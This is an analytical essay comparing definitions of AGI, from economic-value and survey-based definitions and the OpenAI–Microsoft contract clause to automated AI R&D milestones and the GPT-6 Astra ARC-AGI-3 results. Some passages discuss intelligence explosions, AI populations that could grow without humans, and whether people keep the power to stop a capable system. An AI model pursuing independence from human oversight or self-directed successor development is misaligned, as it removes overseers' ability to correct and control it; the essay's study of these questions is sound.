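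Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more fundamentally that economic value is a contentious goal for AI research and that it reduces scientific and social questions to economic metrics. This objection has some force against a company that builds its mission around the definition, but less against a forecaster, who can use wages to measure how far AI has spread without believing that wages measure what work is worth.

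### How much work is "most"

The word "most" in the charter definition is ambiguous because work can be measured in different ways, such as by jobs or by pay. Imagine an economy with 100 workers. Sixty are clerks who earn $40,000 a year each, or $2.4 million in total, and 40 are surgeons who earn $100,000 each, or $4 million in total. A system that outperforms only the clerks covers 60% of the jobs but 37.5% of the pay, so it covers most of the work when measured by jobs but not by pay. The reverse is true of a system that outperforms only the surgeons, which covers 40% of the jobs and 62.5% of the pay.

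The result also depends on whether work is counted in tasks or in jobs. Suppose a system outperforms people at 80% of the tasks in every job but cannot do the rest. It would outperform people at most tasks without being able to do any job in full. People who disagree about whether a current model meets the charter definition may simply be counting work in different units.

The total also changes as AI improves, because automated work tends to fall in price. Suppose the clerical system does the clerks' work for a tenth of their pay. The cost of that work falls from $2.4 million to $240,000, and the value of all work in the economy falls from $6.4 million to $4.24 million. The system's share of economically valuable work drops from 37.5% to under 6%, even though it does the same work as before. The drop would be smaller if people bought more clerical work at the lower price, as they probably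 would. The former clerks also look for jobs that the system cannot do as well. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people currently earn money for, AI could keep improving for a long time without ever outperforming humans at most of it.

The natural remedy is to fix the list of work and its prices at some date, which the charter does not do. The date has to be reasonably recent. Most people worked in farming in 1800, so tractors and combine harvesters would largely meet a definition based on that year's work.

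### Expert-level work that is not physical

In its 2025 briefing, METR defines AGI more narrowly and strictly, as AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work" and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months.

Leaving out physical work changes the result. If the imaginary surgeons spend half their paid time operating, $2 million of their pay is excluded. The system that outperforms only the clerks then covers $2.4 million of the remaining $4.4 million, or about 55% of the pay for non-physical work. That is "most" but hardly "the vast majority". METR's phrase is still vague, but a claim that meets it is much less likely to depend on the choice of unit.

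The condition about months-long projects excludes systems that can do each step of a job but lose track of the whole project. The system described earlier, with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory, might well fail this condition unless its developers found a workaround.

In METR's definition, "automates" could mean that AI can do the work or that it already does. The first reading fits the rest of the briefing better, since METR leaves open whether AGI would depress wages or cause mass unemployment and says this depends partly on how fast people adopt it. Under the second reading, AI would not count as AGI until people had already adopted it for the vast majority of non-physical work.

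### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is a related idea that people often confuse with AGI. METR describes it as emphasising changes to society comparable to the industrial revolution. People who use the term define the technology by its effects, especially on the economy, and not by how intelligent or general it is. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has applied the same approach to AGI by suggesting that real AGI would mean economic growth of 10%. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in size in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

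A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If a company built a system that outperformed people at nearly every job, but governments forbade anyone to use it, the system would meet the charter definition without transforming the economy. A specialised program that discovered how to generate almost free electricity might transform the economy without being able to do most jobs. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates the stages of capability, deployment and societal transformation. Years may pass between them. A definition based on growth has the advantage that economists already measure growth, but they can only measure it afterwards, so the definition would be of little use to anyone who wanted advance warning.

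### How wording changes forecasts

Different wordings can change the predicted date of human-level AI by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 AI researchers took part in October 2023. The survey had two questions that were meant to describe roughly the same achievement:

- "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
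- "Full automation of labour" is possible when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast, which assumed that science would continue without major disruption, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the previous survey, from 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

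This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, although the survey asked when occupations would become automatable and told the researchers to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway. Another likely reason is that "task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" brings to mind a person's whole job, including odd customers and broken equipment. The researchers who answered the occupation question had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid.

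The survey asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, this kind of difference in framing can move the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Turning the answers into one date also takes some judgement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then had to fit a continuous curve to each set of answers and combine the curves, so 2047 is the midpoint of a combined curve and not the middle answer.

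The term "high-level machine intelligence" has had other meanings. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted report of their 2012–2013 survey, uses it for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date in that survey was 2040. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the term for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median of 2030 from an earlier group of forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, which defines AGI by four conditions, put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%. These groups answered at different times and had different expertise, so one cannot attribute the differences to wording alone. The 2023 survey is better evidence of the effect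 of wording because it assigned its questions at random within one group of researchers.

The dates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The most recent comparable survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. For this survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

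- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition addresses several of the charter's ambiguities. Requiring success in every occupation removes the need to decide how much clerks should count relative to surgeons. The 2025 baseline stops the human standard from rising as professionals adopt better AI tools. The cost limit is generous. A system could qualify even if it cost $200,000 to do a year of work that a clerk does for $40,000. The definition in the 2023 survey required machines to be cheaper than people. The wording is still not quite settled, since a footnote in the same announcement describes AGI as beating "top human performance"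 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. An expert who held both median views would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%. The three-year difference from the 2023 forecast does not show that experts moved their forecasts back, because the definition, the panel and the form of the question were all different.

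There is also some reason to think these dates were too cautious. In the same survey, experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Software is only one part of non-physical work, but it is an important one, and the experts had apparently expected most of the year's progress to take longer.

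### The definition as a contract term

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft and said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

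The 36-page contract from 2019 became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The contract replaced the charter's plural "systems" with the singular, which arguably ruled out a collection of specialised programs, though the other ambiguities remained.

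These ambiguities might have mattered less if a neutral party had been responsible for resolving them. But until October 2025, Fortune reports, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, some Microsoft executives considered the contract's AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the beginning, but Microsoft agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. The same sources said that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of economically valuable work, whether measured by jobs, tasks or pay, so it is hard to see how such an agent could have satisfied the contract's wording.

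A later agreement, from 2023, seems to have added a financial test. The companies did not publish it, but in December 2024 The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this test fitted with the older definition. The Decoder describes the profit threshold as an addition to the charter-style wording, so a system would have to meet both. Futurism describes a separate category called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare based on expected profits.

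On either account, profit is a poor measure of ability. If several companies sold equally good systems, competition could push prices so low that even a system better than every professional would earn little. A much weaker system with a huge audience and plenty of advertising might earn $100 billion and replace hardly anyone. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with financial agreements that depend on events anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a specific location or a drug's approval by a certain date. Profits already earned could be checked in this way, but the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to make a forecast, and the two companies had opposite interests in the result.

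The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's decision or on the arrival of AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive position of its cloud service, Azure, in offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
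- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would last through 2032 and now include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or state the definition they would apply. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only two months earlier. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for deciding whether anyone had met it had not changed.

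Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of new terms. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

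That conclusion is well founded for the revenue payments and the exclusive licence, since neither now depends on AGI. The companies did not state it themselves, and their April announcements do not mention AGI. The announcements also do not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The October agreement had tied those rights to the panel's decision, and it remains unclear whether they still depend on it.

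## Definitions based on AI developing AI without people

Some definitions of AGI are based on whether AI can develop AI without people. One common meaning of the term, according to Sarma and colleagues, is a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI R&D and so speed up further progress. AI research employs very few people compared with clerical work or nursing, but these definitions focus on it because AI systems get all their other abilities from AI R&D.

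### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea is about thirty years older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, Good defined this as a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design successors better than itself. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought one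 would probably be built before the end of the twentieth century.

Good started from general ability and treated self-improvement as a consequence, much as Gubrud did later. But his argument relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines. A system could conceivably have that skill and be poor at most other intellectual work, so later writers have been able to define milestones by AI R&D alone.

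"Unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine might design better successors than any person could, yet find each improvement harder than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* using r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

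Suppose AI does all the research, and the total amount of research done has just doubled in a year. The next doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If r = 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes another year. If r = 1.5, the workforce has grown about 2.8 times, and the next doubling takes eight and a half months. If r = 0.8, the workforce has grown 1.7 times, the next doubling takes almost 14 months, and progress gradually slows.

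Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates make Good's intelligence explosion plausible but not certain, because they rest on limited historical data.

### Research interns, coders and researchers

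OpenAI has set two milestones for automating AI research. One is an automated "research intern" that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached this goal by its own measurements. The other, planned for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values).

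Both milestones allow people to stay involved. In the hypothetical mathematics project, a research intern could write the training code, run the three pairs of models and compare their scores. The researcher would still supply the hunch and decide how much the result mattered. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it may have, so outsiders cannot check the declaration against a pass mark. The automated AI researcher would presumably need less direction, but its definition doesn't specify how much less.

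The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published more exact definitions. They come from AI 2027, its detailed scenario of AI progress from April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four milestones:

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Thinking of experiments and choosing between them are not part of the job.
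- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same conditions for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the company's median researcher.
- **Artificial superintelligence** has a comparable lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

A company with 200 researchers would thus have a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 6,000 agents, each finishing in an hour what takes the company's best coder 30 hours. The definition in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* counts research engineers instead of researchers, so if only half of the 200 were engineers, 3,000 agents would be enough.

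Kokotajlo and Lifland expected leading human scientists to direct large teams of superhuman coders at first. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) dropped the 30-fold requirements. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, which lets a project without human coders work as fast as one that has human coders but no AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the research judgment of the company's best researcher, which would make "all human researchers obsolete". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a company as having an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's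 median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

An Automated Coder may still depend heavily on people, despite its name. For example, a company's engineers and AI agents might together produce 100 units of working software a month, while the engineers alone would produce 20 and the agents alone 25. The company would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has an Automated Coder, but losing the engineers would still cut its output by three quarters.

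In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives names to the thresholds. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make some progress there without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing all the people, as in the software example. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move.

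Cotra defines full automation of AI R&D as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This is stricter than parity, though Cotra admits the figure is arbitrary. In the same post, Cotra guessed that AI research had not yet reached even adequacy, because teams of agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but added that learning otherwise would not be a great shock.

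### Recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". People sometimes use the term more broadly for any use of AI to improve AI, which is already routine. The essay also distinguishes full recursive self-improvement from a future in which AI does most of the development but people still choose research directions and judge the results. With full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would depend only on computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently.

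OpenAI uses the abbreviation RSI for the same general idea and acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. Willison (2026) noted that the September announcement never spells out the abbreviation and suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI". The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's version, at least, specifies what the system must produce and what people must no longer contribute.

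A definition based on AI designing its successor takes the supply of computing power for granted, because such a system would still rely on people to make chips, build data centres and run power stations. Cotra therefore treats AI research and AI production as separate fields, each with its own thresholds. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it unproductive to debate whether AGI already exists and instead proposes the milestone of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra called this "a pretty late milestone" but thought it more likely than not within ten years. Weaker versions would depend on how many people the AI population still needed, and whether those people needed expertise or could just follow the AI's instructions.

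The table lists the main milestones in rough order. The position of OpenAI's automated AI researcher is a guess, because the company has not specified its speed, cost or level of supervision.

| Milestone | What AI can do | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled person days | Choosing and specifying the tasks, judging the results |
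| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | As much coding alone as human coders could do without AI | Research judgment, and possibly a good deal of coding |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research on deep learning and alignment | Supervision |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | All AI R&D on software | No research work |
| Full recursive self-improvement (Anthropic) | Designing and developing its own successor | Computing power |
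| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Surviving and growing indefinitely | Nothing |

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

The physicist Anthony Aguirre also includes independence from people in the definition of AGI, but does not tie it to AI research. The 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). This definition excludes a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and AlphaGo, which is extremely capable but only at Go.

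In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or above, can learn new skills, and works "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". No single person meets this standard, which is closer to what a large group of experts could do together. Aguirre uses "partial" AGI for a system that does most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy.

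A full AGI in this sense could do original research, so with enough computing power it could presumably do AI research too. It is much less clear that a system able to do all AI R&D would be AGI.

### The argument from automated AI R&D to AGI

The argument that it would be AGI goes like this:

1. Suppose a system can do all AI R&D without people.
2. AI R&D includes developing AI for other kinds of work, such as law or accounting.
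3. The system could therefore develop AI for any kind of cognitive work, or train itself to do that work.
4. A system that can acquire any ability it lacks is general in effect, even if it lacks many abilities today.

Some of the forecasts already mentioned support this. Anthropic expects the skills involved in automated AI R&D to transfer to the rest of science. Cotra expects AI research supremacy to produce systems that learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than current systems need. No such systems exist yet, and whether the forecasts are right depends a good deal on what "all AI R&D" covers.

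If "all AI R&D" includes making AI good at law, medicine and everything else, the conclusion follows almost immediately. But then establishing that a system does all AI R&D would require checking that it can produce good legal and medical AI, which is nearly as much work as testing for AGI directly. If the phrase means what AI companies concentrate on, such as more efficient training and better coding agents, a system might excel at that work and still be unable to tell whether a legal model is good. The argument then has to show that the system could learn to tell.

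A shortage of **computing power** would slow the system down. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level AI R&D for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They would share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more. Small experiments use less computing power but can give misleading results. In an Anthropic project, AI agents did far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Human researchers have the same difficulties, though. A shortage of computing power limits how many new abilities a system can develop in a year, but it doesn't permanently prevent the system from developing any particular ability.

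**Data** is a more serious obstacle. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt a problem, quickly find out whether it succeeded, and learn from the result. Much of AI research is similar, since an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Feedback on legal work can also be slow, because a badly drafted clause may do no harm until someone sues over it ten years later.

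Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo considers data inefficiency the most plausible remaining barrier to further progress, since current systems need many more examples than people do. He thinks this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data, and his median date for full automation of AI R&D is the end of 2028. His argument is a decent reason to expect automated AI research fairly soon, but it also weakens the link between automating that research and reaching AGI. If AI research is unusually easy for inefficient learners, a system could master it and still be unable to learn jobs that offer few examples.

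Experience of the outside world is hard to speed up. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's view that the external world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Anthropic similarly says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

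Human pharmacologists also have to wait decades, so that delay is not evidence against a system's generality. The system is at a disadvantage where people already have experience it lacks. A litigator with twenty years of practice knows much about judges and opposing lawyers that nobody has written down, and an AI system would have to collect that knowledge from people or start from nothing.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast gives some idea of how much these obstacles might matter, because it treats general ability as a separate step after AI research ability. They estimated that human researchers, with no help from AI and no extra computing power for training, would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence. They also estimated that a superintelligent AI researcher would make software progress 250 times as fast as people alone, which would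 cut the 95 years to less than five months. The same work would take almost four years if progress were 25 times as fast, and 19 years if it were 5 times as fast.

These numbers depend heavily on intuitive judgment, according to the forecast's disclaimer. The 80% confidence interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years. AGI should take less time than artificial superintelligence because it requires less capability. Still, "general in effect" could mean general within months or in twenty years, depending on a speed-up that nobody has been able to observe.

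### An excellent AI developer that gives bad legal advice

A system could develop AI better than any human team but give dangerously bad advice about a lease. It would not be AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system to do well in every primarily non-physical occupation, including law. It might still be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since most well-educated adults cannot practise law either. The interesting question is whether the system could fix its legal advice if someone asked it to.

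Suppose the system spends a weekend training a legal model on published cases and contracts, tests it properly, and gives good advice on Monday. Denying that the system can do legal work would be a quibble, since human lawyers also take time to look things up when they don't know the answer.

If the system instead needs six months, a tenth of the company's computing power and 50,000 contracts marked by experienced lawyers, it is in much the same position as the staff of an AI company today. They can develop models that draft contracts, but nobody concludes from this that they are lawyers. Chollet's definition of intelligence gives the right result in both versions because it accounts for how much practice a system needs to acquire a skill.

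Automated AI R&D is therefore not sufficient for AGI unless the system can also acquire its missing abilities within some reasonable time and budget. One of the AI Futures Project's milestones, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", sets such limits. It describes a system that matches or beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The group said in December 2025 that it had basically abandoned the term AGI, but it later used the term for this milestone. In the December model, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system that needs six months to learn law would miss this deadline for lawyers. It could still qualify if law fell within the remaining 5%, but it would have to be ready for nearly all other remote jobs.

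Automated AI R&D is not necessary for AGI either, under most definitions. A well-educated adult usually cannot do AI research, so a system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains without being able to do it. AI research is also a tiny part of "most economically valuable work", so a system could meet OpenAI's charter definition without it. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success on only 90% of the tasks in each occupation. If the other 10% of an AI researcher's tasks included choosing what to investigate, the system would be AGI but still need people to develop its successor. Aguirre's full AGI comes closest to requiring automated AI R&D, since it covers essentially all cognitive tasks at the level of top experts.

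### Being able to work alone and being allowed to

A system could outperform experts at every cognitive task, including AI research, while the company running it requires a person to approve each step. Morris and colleagues would call this system AGI because they judge what a system can do and rate its autonomy separately. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems" could be read to include or exclude it.

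Aguirre's wording is more helpful because it defines full AGI as working with no *needed* help or oversight. The hypothetical system doesn't need the approvals that the company requires. The company could drop them without changing the model, and it would be strange if that turned the system into AGI. Aguirre also proposes "Tool AI", which *Keep the Future Human* describes as a controllable tool for human use. The safest examples lack two of the three properties. A company rule that restrains a fully capable system protects less than the absence of an ability, because someone has to keep enforcing the rule.

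A company can also permit a system to do AI research without people even if the system is unable to. It could send all its researchers home tomorrow and leave the agents running. If Cotra's guess is right, the research would soon stop, so the absence of people would not be evidence that the agents could do the research alone.

OpenAI said in its September announcement that people still choose research priorities, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. The announcement lists these roles together, but people may hold them for different reasons. They may be choosing the ideas because AI is not yet good enough at it. Anthropic reports that its models still lag well behind people at choosing goals. But a company might want people to make deployment decisions however good AI becomes. In Anthropic's description of full recursive self-improvement,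 people move most of their effort to oversight and verification. A system could therefore be fully capable of developing its successor while people kept the power to stop it.

It is hard to tell what an AI system can do on its own when people are always helping it. Cotra points out that nobody would hand AI research over to AI that was only just adequate, so AI could pass that threshold unnoticed. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have rescued an agent that was stuck, while others may have come from a researcher who had changed her mind. A company could learn more by withholding help on a random sample of projects and comparing the results with those of projects where people helped as usual. It could still require human approval for dangerous steps.

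## Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within four days the heads of two large companies had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Astra is a useful case for comparing the definitions because people drew opposite conclusions from much the same published results.

### The claims

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left it "up to the reader" to decide. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would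 cross "most people's AGI threshold". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a briefing report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He had already said so in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, months before Astra existed. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had proposed an unusual test, asking whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang's September post did not mention that test or any other. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according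 to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, complained of "no evidence and no definitions".

OpenAI's leaders did not all talk this way. Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). At a later preview for customers, he said he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

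The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that first popularised the term "AGI", responded on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, received the most attention.

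### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

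Models improved quickly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in spring 2026. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then gave two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both cases used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information from a task to a model and carries out the model's actions. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

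In a game where pressing a blue square rotates a bridge, Astra might test four theories about the square, reject three, and write down "blue rotates bridge". With the standard harness, it has that note on the next turn but no longer has the reasoning behind it. If the bridge later does something unexpected, Astra may have to test the rejected theories again. With the Provider Adapter, it still has the reasoning and can start from there.

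ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (notes only) | Provider Adapter (reasoning preserved) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did better at the lowest setting than at the highest setting with notes alone. This suggests that its main difficulty under the standard harness was keeping track of what it had learned. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% less text with the Provider Adapter, including its reasoning.

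The standard harness score is better for comparing models, because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. OpenAI argues that preserved reasoning is closer to how people use its products, which makes the higher score a better guide to what Astra can do in practice. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only a notepad would find these games hard too. Still, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a skill. Chollet accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder.

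The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* overstate Astra's lead over other models. They list Astra at 99.9%, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote saying that Astra ran with changed settings. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Astra was still well ahead in all of these comparisons.

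### What the games show about ability

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve. The baseline came from roughly 500 members of the public and was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It left out people who got stuck, so Astra beat a somewhat stronger group than the general public.

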